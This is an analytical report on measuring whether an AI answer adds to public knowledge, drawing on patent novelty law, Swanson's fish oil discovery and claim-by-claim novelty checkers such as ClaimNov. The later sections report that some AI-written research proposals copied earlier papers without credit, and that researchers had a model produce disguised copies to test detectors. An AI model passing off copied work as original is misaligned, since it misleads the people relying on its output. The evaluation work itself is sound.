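*In re LeGrice* (1962), a case in the USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), concerned roses that had appeared in colour pictures in catalogues more than a year before the breeder applied for a patent. The court held that the catalogues did not put the roses in the public domain because they left out the grafting information plant breeders needed to reproduce them. In *Ex parte Thomson* (1992), publications described a cotton variety whose seeds were already on sale. The patent office's appeal board treated those publications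 as enabling because a skilled grower could plant the seeds.

This distinction helps answer the remark that something is "all on the internet anyway", because a page that names or pictures a thing may not enable anyone to make it. However, the legal standard is lower than an evaluator might want. The source does not have to explain what the invention is for or prove that it works, and it can leave out whatever skilled people already know. Such omissions can stop a beginner, even though a professional may fill them in without noticing.

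The examiner can also presume that a source is enabling, and the applicant then has to show that it isn't. In an evaluation, the same presumption could make public text look more useful than it is.

### Unnoticed properties and general statements

A source inherently discloses a feature if the feature necessarily follows from what the source describes, even if nobody noticed it at the time (USPTO, *Requirements of Rejection Based on Inherency; Burden of Proof*, 2024). A mere possibility that the feature is present is not enough.

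In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), the applicants claimed a corrosion-resistant titanium alloy containing small amounts of molybdenum and nickel. A Russian article had described an alloy with percentages inside the claimed ranges. The claim failed even though the article did not mention corrosion, because an alloy with the same composition has the same properties. In *In re Schreiber* (1997), a claim to a cone-shaped top for dispensing popcorn failed because an old patent described a conical spout, used mainly on oil cans. A larger version of the spout would have let out a few kernels at a time in the way the applicant described.

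These decisions make sense if the purpose is to stop someone from taking an existing object away from the public, but they fit badly with measuring uplift. Suppose an engineer had learned from a model that the alloy in the Russian article resists corrosion. The alloy was old, but the article did not mention this property, and the engineer could now use the alloy in places where ordinary metal would rust. Under a test based on inherency, the information would still count as already public.

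Novelty is also hard to judge when a source makes a general statement and the claim is about a specific case. The leading decision, the C.C.P.A.'s *Application of Petering* (1962), usually cited as *In re Petering*, concerned a general chemical formula covering many compounds. According to BlueIron's *MPEP § 2131.02*, such a formula anticipates a specific compound only if a skilled reader would "at once envisage" that compound. The reader must be able to draw or name each compound in the class, though the source's stated preferences can narrow the class first.

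A mechanical example is a manual that recommends fixing a lid "with any suitable fastener". That phrase covers thousands of parts, so it would not disclose a particular spring clip. If the manual instead recommended "a hinge, a clip or a screw", a reader would immediately think of all three, and an examiner would probably reject a claim to a lid with a clip as not new.

The Federal Circuit extended this reasoning to combinations in *Kennametal v. Ingersoll* (2015), as the USPTO's *Genus-Species Situations* (2022) explains. A source that describes all the parts of a combination can anticipate it without spelling it out, provided that a skilled reader would at once envisage the parts together. This is the closest anticipation comes to recognising synthesis, but all the parts must still be in one source. Under a later decision, *Nidec*, examiners cannot use this idea to supply a part that the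 source lacks.

### Obviousness

Section 103 applies when no single source describes the whole invention. The examiner asks whether the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". How the inventor arrived at it, whether by luck or long effort, makes no difference.

The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) restates the framework from a Supreme Court case, *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). The examiner establishes what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. Other evidence can matter, such as commercial success, unexpected results, a long-unmet need, or others' failed attempts to meet it.

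The person of ordinary skill is an imaginary person whom the law presumes to know the relevant art, even if it appeared in an obscure journal. To set the level of skill, examiners consider the problems that arise in the field, how earlier workers solved them, how fast the field moves, how sophisticated its technology is and how educated its active workers are. They then judge what would be obvious to this person, rather than to the inventor, a judge, a layman or a genius.

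Before *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Federal Circuit often required a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the sources. The Supreme Court held in that case that the Federal Circuit had applied this test too rigidly, because a skilled person has ordinary creativity and can often fit several patents together "like pieces of a puzzle". An examiner may therefore rely on common sense to explain a combination, but has to give reasons.

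The USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024) lists seven kinds of reason for concluding that an invention is obvious, and others are possible. For example, an invention may be obvious if it substitutes one known part for another, applies a technique that had already improved similar devices, or results from trying each of a small number of predictable solutions. Examiners can still rely on a suggestion in the prior art, but they no longer need one.

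Each source used to show obviousness must also come from the inventor's field or be reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. In *In re Bigio* (2004), toothbrush patents counted against a claim to a hairbrush, partly because a person could use a toothbrush on facial hair. The law does not expect inventors to know everything outside their field, so it is harder to show that combining sources from distant fields was obvious. Anticipation has no such limit, which is why an oil-can spout could defeat a claim to a popcorn dispenser.

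### One claim under both tests

*Sundance v. DeMonte Fabricating* (2008) concerned a cover for trucks, swimming pools and other structures. A simplified version of the claim might read: "A cover for a swimming pool, comprising (a) several panels that a user can replace separately and (b) a mechanism that opens and closes the cover." One earlier source described a cover that was easy to repair because the owner could replace a damaged panel. Another described a mechanised cover, which was easy to open.

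To test for anticipation, the examiner compares each source with the whole claim. The panel cover has element (a) but no mechanism, and the mechanised cover has element (b) but no replaceable panels. A mechanised cover does not inherently have replaceable panels, since it can be a single sheet. No single source contains both elements, so the claim is new under section 102.

For obviousness, the examiner may use both sources, which are in the same field. The only difference from the claim is that nobody had put the panels and the mechanism together. To reject the claim as a predictable combination of known parts, the examiner has to find that:

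1. the prior art included every element, although not in one source;
2. a skilled person could have combined the elements by known methods, with each doing the same job as before;
3. a skilled person would have recognised that the results were predictable.

In *Sundance*, the Federal Circuit found that the panels and the mechanism worked the same way in the combined cover as they had separately. A skilled person would have expected the combined cover to be easy to repair and easy to open, so the claim was obvious.

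The result depends on what the sources contain. The first row of this table is the simplified claim, and the others are invented variations.

| Earlier sources | Does one source anticipate the claim? | Is the claim obvious? |
|---|---|---|
| One source describes replaceable panels and another a mechanised cover | No | Yes |
| A brochure explains how to build a mechanised cover with replaceable panels | Yes | No need to decide |
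| A brochure only names such a cover, and nobody skilled could build one from it | No | Possibly, since the brochure still counts for what it suggests |
| Manuals warn that panels jam the mechanism, but the applicant's cover works well | No | Probably not |

The last row resembles *Crocs v. International Trade Commission* (2010). Crocs had claimed a foam clog with a foam heel strap that could pivot and stayed in position because of friction. An earlier shoe had the same foam base, and an earlier patent described straps made of elastic or another flexible material. The commission found the combination obvious. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the prior art had discouraged foam straps, which were likely to stretch and be uncomfortable. The strap patent had also treated friction as a problem. In the Crocs design, friction held the strap away from the heel until the wearer needed it, so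 the combination did more than anyone would have predicted.

The commission and the court were both expert bodies, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the same two sources. An evaluator using this test would have to expect similar disagreements.

### The danger of hindsight

Once someone has seen the combined pool cover, putting panels on a mechanised cover seems easy. To guard against this hindsight, Section 103 requires examiners to judge what was obvious before the filing date. In *W.L. Gore v. Garlock* (1983), the Federal Circuit said the decision-maker must forget what the inventor taught and "cast the mind back" to the time of the invention. In *KSR*, however, the Supreme Court warned against worrying so much about hindsight that decision-makers exclude common sense.

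Evaluators have a similar problem when they check a model's answer against public text. They know from the answer which facts matter, so they can search for each one and conclude that anyone could have put them together. Someone without the answer would have had to pick those facts out of everything else written on the subject.

Hindsight is a particular risk when the hard part was finding the cause of a problem. In *In re Sponnoble* (1969), the invention was a vial with a rubber plug separating a liquid from a solid. Moisture was reaching the solid, and people in the field believed it passed around the plug through tiny cracks in the glass. The inventor discovered that it was passing through the rubber itself and chose a less permeable plug. Changing the plug is simple once one knows the cause, but the court found nothing in the prior art to suggest the change.

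Discovering the cause of a problem does not always make the solution patentable. In *In re Wiseman* (1979), the applicants had put grooves in carbon brakes to let steam escape and so reduce fading. Another source had already described grooves that reduced fading in brakes made of a different material. The court held that the applicants' solution was obvious even if they had discovered a new cause of fading, because the same solution was already known for a similar problem.

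If textbooks already described the same fault in other germanium sets, the radio diagnosis would resemble *Wiseman*, because a repairer would have had good reason to replace the transistor. If every repairer had blamed the loudspeaker instead, identifying the transistor as the cause would be more like the discovery in *Sponnoble*, even though all the facts about germanium were in print.

### Applying the tests to a model's answer

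No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to use either test. Both were designed to decide who may own an invention, and each would give misleading results in a different way if used to measure uplift.

An anticipation test would count almost any synthesis as new. The radio diagnosis would pass because no single page states it, even if every professional repairer would have reached it in a minute. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a medical discovery assembled from separate published papers, would also pass. An evaluator using this test would overestimate what models add, especially since a model can easily combine two well-known facts that nobody has bothered to publish together.

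An answer that fails the anticipation test, and so is not new, could still be harmful. If the collector's archive had a subject catalogue, its manual would be prior art and the paragraph would not be new, even though it enabled the owner to fix the radio.

The obviousness test handles combinations better, because it depends on whether someone would have had a reason to make them. Its weakness is that it is based on a person of ordinary skill, while OpenAI's threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background. The person of ordinary skill may have far more training than these novices, and is assumed to know all the relevant art without having to search for it. In a field where most active workers have doctorates, an answer could be legally obvious but well beyond a novice. An evaluator using the test would then count the help they are worried about as adding nothing.

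Imagining a less educated reader would not solve this problem by itself. A novice often struggles to find the right source or doesn't know it exists, but the law presumes that the reader already knows the art. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer because its tiers consider how hard the help is for a non-specialist to find.

Patent examiners and evaluators also start from different defaults. The statute entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can explain why not, so a claim counts as new until someone finds a source against it. An evaluator who used this default would count every failed search as uplift, just as with exact lookup. A false answer can also easily be new. Patent law separately requires applicants to explain how to make and use their inventions, but checking a chatbot's answer for novelty would not show whether the advice works.

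### Language models and patent novelty

Lee, who has trained language models on patents, has asked whether text is obvious if a model assigns it a high probability. The idea is attractive because it would replace an imaginary reader with a number. It also fits some cases, such as *Crocs*. Writing about shoes before that patent discouraged foam straps, so a model trained on it would probably have assigned a low probability to a sentence recommending them.

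But the probability of a text depends on its length and wording as well as its idea. A model calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, so longer texts tend to score lower. A claim of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000. A claim of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores about 1 in 1,000, although each token was harder to predict. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for the choice of words. A model might put nearly all its probability on words for the parts of a pool cover but divide it among "panels", "sections", "segments" and "slats".

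Using such a score in evaluations raises two further problems. A model usually writes by choosing tokens it rates as likely, so if it scored its own answers, most would seem obvious, including the ones that help a novice most. If a newer model did the scoring, its training data might include the patent or the answer, which would introduce the hindsight that section 103 is meant to exclude.

*Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) tests models directly on the examiner's task, using a dataset built from real examination cases. The model compares a claim with the prior art that the examiner cited. Models that generate text judged novelty with reasonable accuracy, while models trained only to classify did poorly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

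The task resembles the second and third steps of anticipation. ClaimNov divides up a text in a similar way, checking research proposals claim by claim against earlier papers. In the patent dataset, however, the examiner had already found the relevant document. An evaluator checking whether a model's answer is public must still do that search, and the answer may depend on several documents that no examiner has ever cited together.

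## A medical discovery assembled from separate published papers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. In this condition, cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes so sharply that blood can stop flowing. Swanson, who was not a physician, put the idea together from other people's published papers without doing any experiment. It became the standard example of a discovery made by synthesis.

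### The two groups of papers

A few reports had found that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and stiffer red blood cells. Viscous blood flows less easily, and red cells have to bend to get through the narrowest vessels, so both changes might make poor circulation worse. Separate studies of diet had found that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about the effect of fish oil on blood and 34 about how similar changes in blood might relieve Raynaud's. The two groups hardly cited each other. Three years later, in the letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson described the hypothesis as "not previously proposed".

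Accounts of how he found it differ. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for biomedical researchers, describes an orderly search in which he began with papers on Raynaud's, saw reports of viscous blood, and decided to look at blood factors in general. He then searched that literature, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's, and found fish oil. But Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, notes that Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser later said the discovery was accidental. The blog essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* adds, citing Smalheiser, that Swanson had Raynaud's syndrome himself. The orderly search may therefore describe how he documented the link better than how he first noticed it.

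According to Aamot, Swanson made his early discoveries by hand, with ordinary search tools, and developed a computer program called Arrowsmith later because reading hundreds of papers took so long. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, credits the discovery to Arrowsmith, which appears to be a mistake.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

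Swanson called what he had found "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that people could draw from published work but that nobody has drawn because the pieces are in separate fields. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists several forms it can take. One is a published refutation that supporters of a hypothesis have overlooked. The fish oil case is an example of another, "an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises".

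In Swanson's terms, a literature is a set of papers on one topic that often cite each other. Two literatures are complementary if facts from each can be combined into something new. They are disjoint if they share no articles and rarely or never cite each other. Swanson expected to find undiscovered public knowledge in literatures that are both complementary and disjoint, since a useful combination exists but few people are in a position to see it.

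The reasoning that joins them is known as the A-B-C pattern:

1. One literature reports that A affects B. Fish oil lowers blood viscosity.
2. Another literature reports that B is connected with C. Raynaud's patients tend to have high blood viscosity.
3. The hypothesis is that A affects C, so fish oil may help Raynaud's patients.

Aamot points out that the steps are not logically sound. High viscosity might result from Raynaud's or accompany it harmlessly, in which case lowering it would not help the patient's fingers. Fish oil's effect might also be too small to matter. The direction of each effect is also important, because a food that thickened the blood would fit the same pattern of linked topics but be more likely to do harm. The pattern produces a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

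### The clinical trial

Doctors at Albany Medical College reported a test of fish oil in April 1988 and published it in full the following year. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) describes a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. The daily dose of fish oil contained 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 grams of docosahexaenoic acid, the two main omega-3 fatty acids in fish. After 12 weeks, everyone took olive oil for another five weeks.

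The researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the patients' fingers in room air and in water baths at temperatures down to 10°C. They used a stopwatch to time how long blood took to stop flowing in the studied finger. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma, did not improve. At the start, 11 primary patients in the fish oil group and nine in the olive oil group had an attack in the laboratory. At the six- or twelve-week visit, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. In the coldest bath, finger blood pressure averaged 32 mm Hg higher in the primary patients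 taking fish oil than in those taking olive oil.

Swanson cited the trial as support for his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. Later writers often describe it as confirmation or even proof, which is too strong for a trial of 32 people. DiGiacomo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in 11 with one in nine, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. The reported outcomes are finger blood pressure, blood flow and the onset of attacks, not viscosity or the flexibility of red cells, so fish oil may have helped by some route other than the one Swanson proposed.

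Few researchers followed up the result. Fifteen years later, Wren searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied mixed cryoglobulinemia, a blood disorder. That is consistent with the Albany trial, in which patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, included three randomised trials of essential fatty acids.

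### Why comparing one source at a time fails

Suppose someone had asked in 1985 whether the fish oil hypothesis was already public. Exact lookup could have found phrases about lower viscosity in the diet papers and higher viscosity in the Raynaud's papers, but no sentence recommending fish oil for Raynaud's. If a search for both topics together had found any documents, someone would still have had to read them to learn whether they proposed the treatment.

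Under the anticipation test, the hypothesis was new because no single source stated it. It stopped being new when Swanson published an article containing the whole argument, even though nobody had learned anything more about blood or fish oil.

The obviousness test allows an examiner to combine sources, so the result depends on whether a skilled person had a reason to join these two literatures. There is a good case that such a person did, because a specialist who knew that patients' blood was too viscous had reason to look for anything that makes it less viscous, and the law presumes that the specialist knew the relevant reports. But only a few reports mentioned viscosity, and apparently nobody had proposed the treatment.

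The scarcity of citations between the two groups doesn't establish whether the connection was obvious. That depends on whether researchers had reason to make it, and people can miss an easy step for years if each half of it is in a different journal. The abstract of the Albany trial doesn't mention Swanson, and it bases the expected benefit on evidence that omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to a shortage of blood. If the Albany doctors had the idea independently, at least some specialists had a reason to connect the topics by 1988, though perhaps not Swanson's reason.

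Exact lookup and anticipation both examine documents one at a time and count a statement as public if at least one document contains it. But the support for the fish oil hypothesis was split between two documents. A checker could correctly answer "no" for every paper in the library and still miss that two of them together suggested a treatment. A larger corpus would help only if it included a paper that had already made the connection. Recognising paraphrases would not help, because the "no" answers were already correct.

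Checking pairs of documents instead is possible in principle, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of documents. Swanson's two groups of 25 and 34 articles form 850 pairs with one article from each group. Wren analysed 12.9 million records from Medline, the main database of biomedical papers, and these form about 83 trillion pairs. Many discoveries would need three or more papers.

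Someone who already has the hypothesis can skip nearly all of this work by running two searches, one for fish oil and blood and another for blood and Raynaud's. This shortcut again exposes evaluators to the hindsight problem that patent examiners face.

### Whether the conclusion was already public

On one view, the hypothesis was public before 1986 because its premises were. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, argued that public knowledge is not just the sum of what individuals know. A century-old discovery in the published record can still be part of it, even if no living person has read about it. Davies applies a similar idea to conclusions that nobody has drawn, which he describes as knowledge implicit in the literature. Swanson also called the knowledge public. If this view is right, a model that combined the same papers in 1985 would have added nothing to what public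 text already contained.

The opposing view is that finding and joining the papers was the contribution. Davies also gives this view some support, pointing out that nobody will draw the inference unless somebody retrieves the information. Swanson called the unconnected literatures "potential sources of new knowledge", which suggests that the knowledge did not exist until someone connected them.

Wilson's example supports the first view less than it seems to, because a reader who opened the right volume would find the century-old discovery stated there, whereas no volume in the library of 1985 stated the fish oil hypothesis.

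The first view is most convincing when the premises guarantee the conclusion. If one table gives the weight of a capsule and another gives the number in a bottle, it would be odd to call the total weight a discovery. The published premises did not guarantee the fish oil hypothesis. They could all have been true and the treatment still useless, as it apparently was for patients with secondary Raynaud's. The premises were public in 1985. Swanson added a hypothesis worth testing, and the Albany doctors added evidence about whether it was true.

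Neither view measures uplift. A doctor who read Swanson's article in 1986 gained a specific treatment to investigate. The value of that depends on how likely the doctor was to think of the treatment without the article, and counting the facts already in print cannot establish that probability.

### The flood of false links

Swanson's work started the field of literature-based discovery, which uses computers to look for more undiscovered public knowledge. Its main difficulty is that almost any two topics in medicine are linked through some third topic.

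Wren built a network of 112,805 medical terms, including diseases, drugs and genes, and linked two terms whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. This produced 10.9 million links, an average of about 193 per term. If each of a term's 193 neighbours led to 193 different terms, two steps would reach some 37,000 terms, a third of the network. Overlap between neighbours lowers that figure, but very common terms raise it. "Blood" appeared in 17.5% of the records, so any term linked to it is two steps from a great many others. Wren concluded that finding implied links is easy and that the problem is deciding which deserve attention.

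Wren's own rankings show how hard that is. When he ranked the terms connected with Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. Vague entries such as "blood" and "females" tended to be at the top of such lists. A second method, which gave more weight to specific associations, put more relevant entries at the top but moved fish oil down to 1,512th. Wren's records ran to 2003, long after the discovery, and he suggests that the low rank partly reflects how little research had followed it.

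*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports a better result using only records from before 1986. The researchers found 1,852 possible linking terms for Raynaud's and classed 8% of them as useful. Fish oil ranked 141st. They then trained a program to discard unhelpful linking terms and restricted the rest to suitable categories. This left 47 linking terms, and fish oil rose to 80th. With a different ranking rule, it rose from 128th to 45th. A researcher working down the list without knowing the answer would still have considered dozens of other candidates first.

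These lists also make it hard to hold that a conclusion is public whenever its premises are. If every A-B-C inference from published papers counts as public, then so do the thousands of false ones, and the public record "contains" the claim that each of those candidates affects Raynaud's. Such a record would not help a doctor choose a treatment. Much of Swanson's contribution was choosing one link out of a very large number.

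Tests on later literature give similar results. Aamot describes an evaluation by Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, who divided Medline at a cut-off date, generated links from the earlier part and counted how many appeared in the later part. The most precise method found 54% of the later links, and about 8.8% of its suggestions were right. Another method found 88% of the later links, but only 2.3% of its suggestions were right.

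Supporters of the field have several replies. Aamot notes that some of the links counted as false in such a test may be true but not yet reported. The test can also err the other way, because two terms can appear in the same paper without anyone having discovered a connection. In an essay for the OECD, four practitioners, including Smalheiser and Hahn-Powell, accept that the number of possible links is "astronomical" and treat filtering them as the central task. They also argue that a high success rate is a poor goal on its own, because the suggestions most likely to be true are small steps from what is known, such as trying a second steroid where a first one worked, and specialists find these the least interesting. A surprising suggestion is less likely to be right but more valuable if it is.

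Better filtering may require richer information than pairs of terms. Pu, Beck and Verspoor (2025) found that the pairwise links in a recent system limited what it could infer. Small and Garfield (1989), in a reply to Swanson's letter, had suggested looking for longer chains. They thought papers about blood might connect the fish oil and Raynaud's papers through several steps of citation. They acknowledged that longer chains would multiply the number of hypotheses, but thought the diversity might be good. Swanson's response, according to its title, was that an absence of citations can be a valuable clue. Missing citations can help identify places where nobody has looked, but cannot show whether there is anything to find there.

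The results have been modest. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups, and experiments have confirmed some of them. Practitioners in the field did most of the published analyses, and biomedical researchers have made limited use of the tools. Smalheiser and colleagues blame this partly on the difficulty of the task and partly on tools that are slow, hard to use and poor at explaining their suggestions.

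### Replications that start from the answer

Researchers have tested most programs for literature-based discovery by checking whether they can rediscover the fish oil link or another of Swanson's findings. Aamot objects that Swanson never meant his discoveries to be a benchmark, and that success at one task known in advance does not show that a program would succeed at others.

The risk of hindsight is greatest in closed discovery, where the researcher specifies both A and C and the program looks for a B that connects them. In open discovery, the researcher specifies only the starting point. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a closed test that used only sentences from before 1986, to exclude Swanson's paper. But the researchers had entered "fish oil" and its main active ingredient as the target, so the query contained the answer that the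 cut-off date was meant to exclude. They also ran an open search, which is a harder test, but even then the people designing a program know which result it should produce.

Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, tried to recover the detail of Swanson's argument as well as its conclusion. They divided the argument into 19 associations and recovered 14 of them through a process they describe as semi-automatic, partly by adding structured background knowledge to fill gaps in the literature. This is a more demanding replication than producing a list that includes fish oil, and the result suggests that the papers alone did not supply everything Swanson used.

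Replications can also succeed by accident. Weeber and colleagues' program reproduced both the fish oil discovery and Swanson's later link between magnesium and migraine. But the software that identified medical concepts had treated "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as magnesium, which made the migraine result look better than it was.

According to the blog essay, Kostoff and colleagues also accuse Swanson himself of hindsight. They see his method as a way to gather evidence for a guess that someone has already made. This is plausible because his own illness gave him a reason to start with Raynaud's and perhaps some idea of which remedies to examine. But a patient's hunch can be correct, and the objection does not show that anyone had published the hypothesis before him. The objection does more to weaken the claim that a program could have found the link from the text alone, because a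 program searching Medline in 1985 would not have had a patient's hunch to direct it to fish oil.

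## Checking research proposals claim by claim against earlier papers

The programs that followed Swanson's work generate ideas from published papers. A newer group of programs takes an idea and checks whether earlier papers already contain it. Developers of automated research systems use these checks because language models can write proposals far faster than anyone can test them. The checks compare content instead of wording, which makes them the closest automated counterpart to a patent examiner's work, although nobody built them for misuse evaluation.

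### Experts who presumed plagiarism

How new an AI-written idea seems depends partly on the reader's task. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto with 104 researchers. Raters who did not know where each proposal came from gave the AI proposals higher novelty scores than the human ones.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts judged 12 of the documents (24%) to be copies, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. Including cases that the original authors had not confirmed raises the share to 36%. Some of the copies reworded a single paper's method step by step.

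Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge a risk of confirmation bias, since an expert who expects plagiarism may see it in an ordinary resemblance. The original authors' confirmation helps, although they have an interest in receiving credit. The usual way of asking errs in the other direction, because a rater who has never read the source will think an old idea is new. The 24% figure is therefore better as evidence that copying is common than as an exact rate.

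Automatic detectors did much worse than the experts. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use, had 0% accuracy on copied documents, as did OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers. Methods that combined a literature search with a language model reached 51% to 68%. Accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers supplied the source paper, so most of the difficulty was in finding that paper rather than in recognising the copied idea.

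*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans*, a 2026 paper on multi-workflow pipelines, is more optimistic. It argues that models copy less when they develop an idea over several steps than when they answer a single prompt. Its evidence is experts' novelty ratings, which averaged 4.00 out of 5 for plans about AI and 3.20 for chemistry and biotechnology. The study included no plagiarism checks, so it doesn't show how many highly rated plans had an unacknowledged source.

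### How ClaimNov works

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-stage checker called ClaimNov. (Their group is not the one behind infini-gram and OLMoTrace.) ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims because most good research combines something new with a lot that is already known.

1. Extraction: GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reads the proposal and lists its main contributions, usually two or three. It labels each one as a problem, a methodology, a resource or a result. The program does the same for the abstract of every paper in a pool of earlier work.
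2. Retrieval: the program converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the earlier claims of the same type with the most similar embeddings, taking at most one from each paper. It takes ten from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.
3. Entailment: GPT-4o mini compares the new claim with each of these earlier claims, one pair at a time, and rates how much of the new claim the earlier one covers.
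4. Aggregation: a formula combines the ratings into a coverage score for each claim and a novelty score for the whole proposal.
5. Verdict: a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the abstracts of the matched papers. It rejects the proposal if one of those papers has substantially the same core problem and core approach, and it names the paper.

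The entailment scale has five levels, which the program converts to scores between 0 and 1.

| Level | What the earlier claim covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the claims are unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Only the topic | 0.25 |
| 3 | Part of the new claim, with important differences | 0.5 |
| 4 | Most of it, with minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | All of its substance | 1 |

People find these levels hard to apply consistently. In a test on 50 pairs of claims, human annotators chose the same level only 41% of the time and were within one level of each other 74% of the time.

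To calculate coverage, the program sorts a claim's scores from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average. The best match has a weight of 1, and each later match has half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (first score + 0.5 × second score + 0.25 × third score + …) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

novelty of the claim = 1 − coverage

Suppose a claim has three matches, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The numerator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125 and the denominator is 1.75, so coverage is 0.75 and novelty is 0.25.

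Averaging gives a coverage of only about 0.5 when one earlier paper covers a claim completely and nine others are unrelated to it. Ten papers that each cover part of the claim also give 0.5. A patent examiner would treat these cases very differently, because a claim is anticipated only if a single source covers all of it.

The novelty of a whole proposal is a weighted average of the novelty of its claims. Problems have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methodologies 0.2 and resources 0.1, which reflects the researchers' view of what matters in AI research. One of their examples is a disguised copy of a paper on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error. ClaimNov found two methodology claims with a novelty of 0.39 each, a result claim with 0.38 and a problem claim with 0.75:

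(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.52

A score of 0.52 makes the copy look half new. The claim with the highest novelty and the largest weight was about which tasks the researchers would test the method on, and the program had retrieved only one weak match for it. The final judge still rejected the proposal, because the original paper covered the other three claims at level 4. Liu and colleagues found that the scores ranked claims sensibly but gave no good cut-off between new and old, so they left the decision to the judge.

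### The disguised papers

To test the checker, the researchers needed proposals that they knew to be copies. They took 100 papers selected as spotlights for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. All of them had first appeared after March 2026, too late for the models in the test to have seen them in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as a new proposal in four ways:

- It changed "we did" to "we propose" and kept the technical content close to the original.
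- It paraphrased the whole text in different vocabulary.
- It gave the work a new motivation, reordered the contributions and removed the method's name.
- It began from a different theoretical or practical starting point and replaced specific numbers with general statements, so that a hurried reader would think the idea was unrelated.

A disguise could share at most 2% of its six-word sequences with the original. For the two hardest kinds of disguise, the model also had to confirm that the core contribution was unchanged. The researchers then put each original in a pool with up to 19 similar earlier papers. They dropped five originals that had no similar earlier papers, which left 380 disguises of 95 papers. A good checker should reject a disguise while the original is in the pool and accept it once the original is removed.

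The researchers also needed ideas that a checker should accept. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 proposals from 30 recent papers, and another model compared these with papers from before and after the cut-off. They kept 400 proposals with at least one contribution that appeared in the later papers and none that appeared in the earlier ones. Rejecting one of these counts as a false alarm, because at least part of the idea was later carried out.

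ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguises (97%) and rejected 1.5% of the 400 ideas that were later realized. The researchers ran seven existing checks on the same material, and a simple claim-by-claim check modelled on the OpenNovelty system.

| Check | When it rejects a proposal | Disguises caught, of 380 | Rejected without the original, of 380 | False alarms on 400 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Its keywords or title overlap enough with one paper's | 85 | 0 | 0% |
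| ScholarEval | Its average score against the eight nearest papers is too low | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ResearchAgent | A model rates its originality at 3 out of 5 or lower | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | Any of five close papers has the same problem and approach | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | A model searches and finds it not novel, or reaches no decision | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
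| AI Scientist, version 2 | A model finds it not novel after reading the ten nearest papers | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| OpenNovelty-style check | Earlier work establishes every contribution | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | A paper is nearly identical to it | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | One paper has the same core problem and approach | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ARC, which compares keywords, is the only check in the table that uses no language model. It caught 90% of the lightest disguises, which kept most of the technical vocabulary, and none of the other three kinds. A thorough paraphrase therefore evades ARC, just as it evades an exact phrase search.

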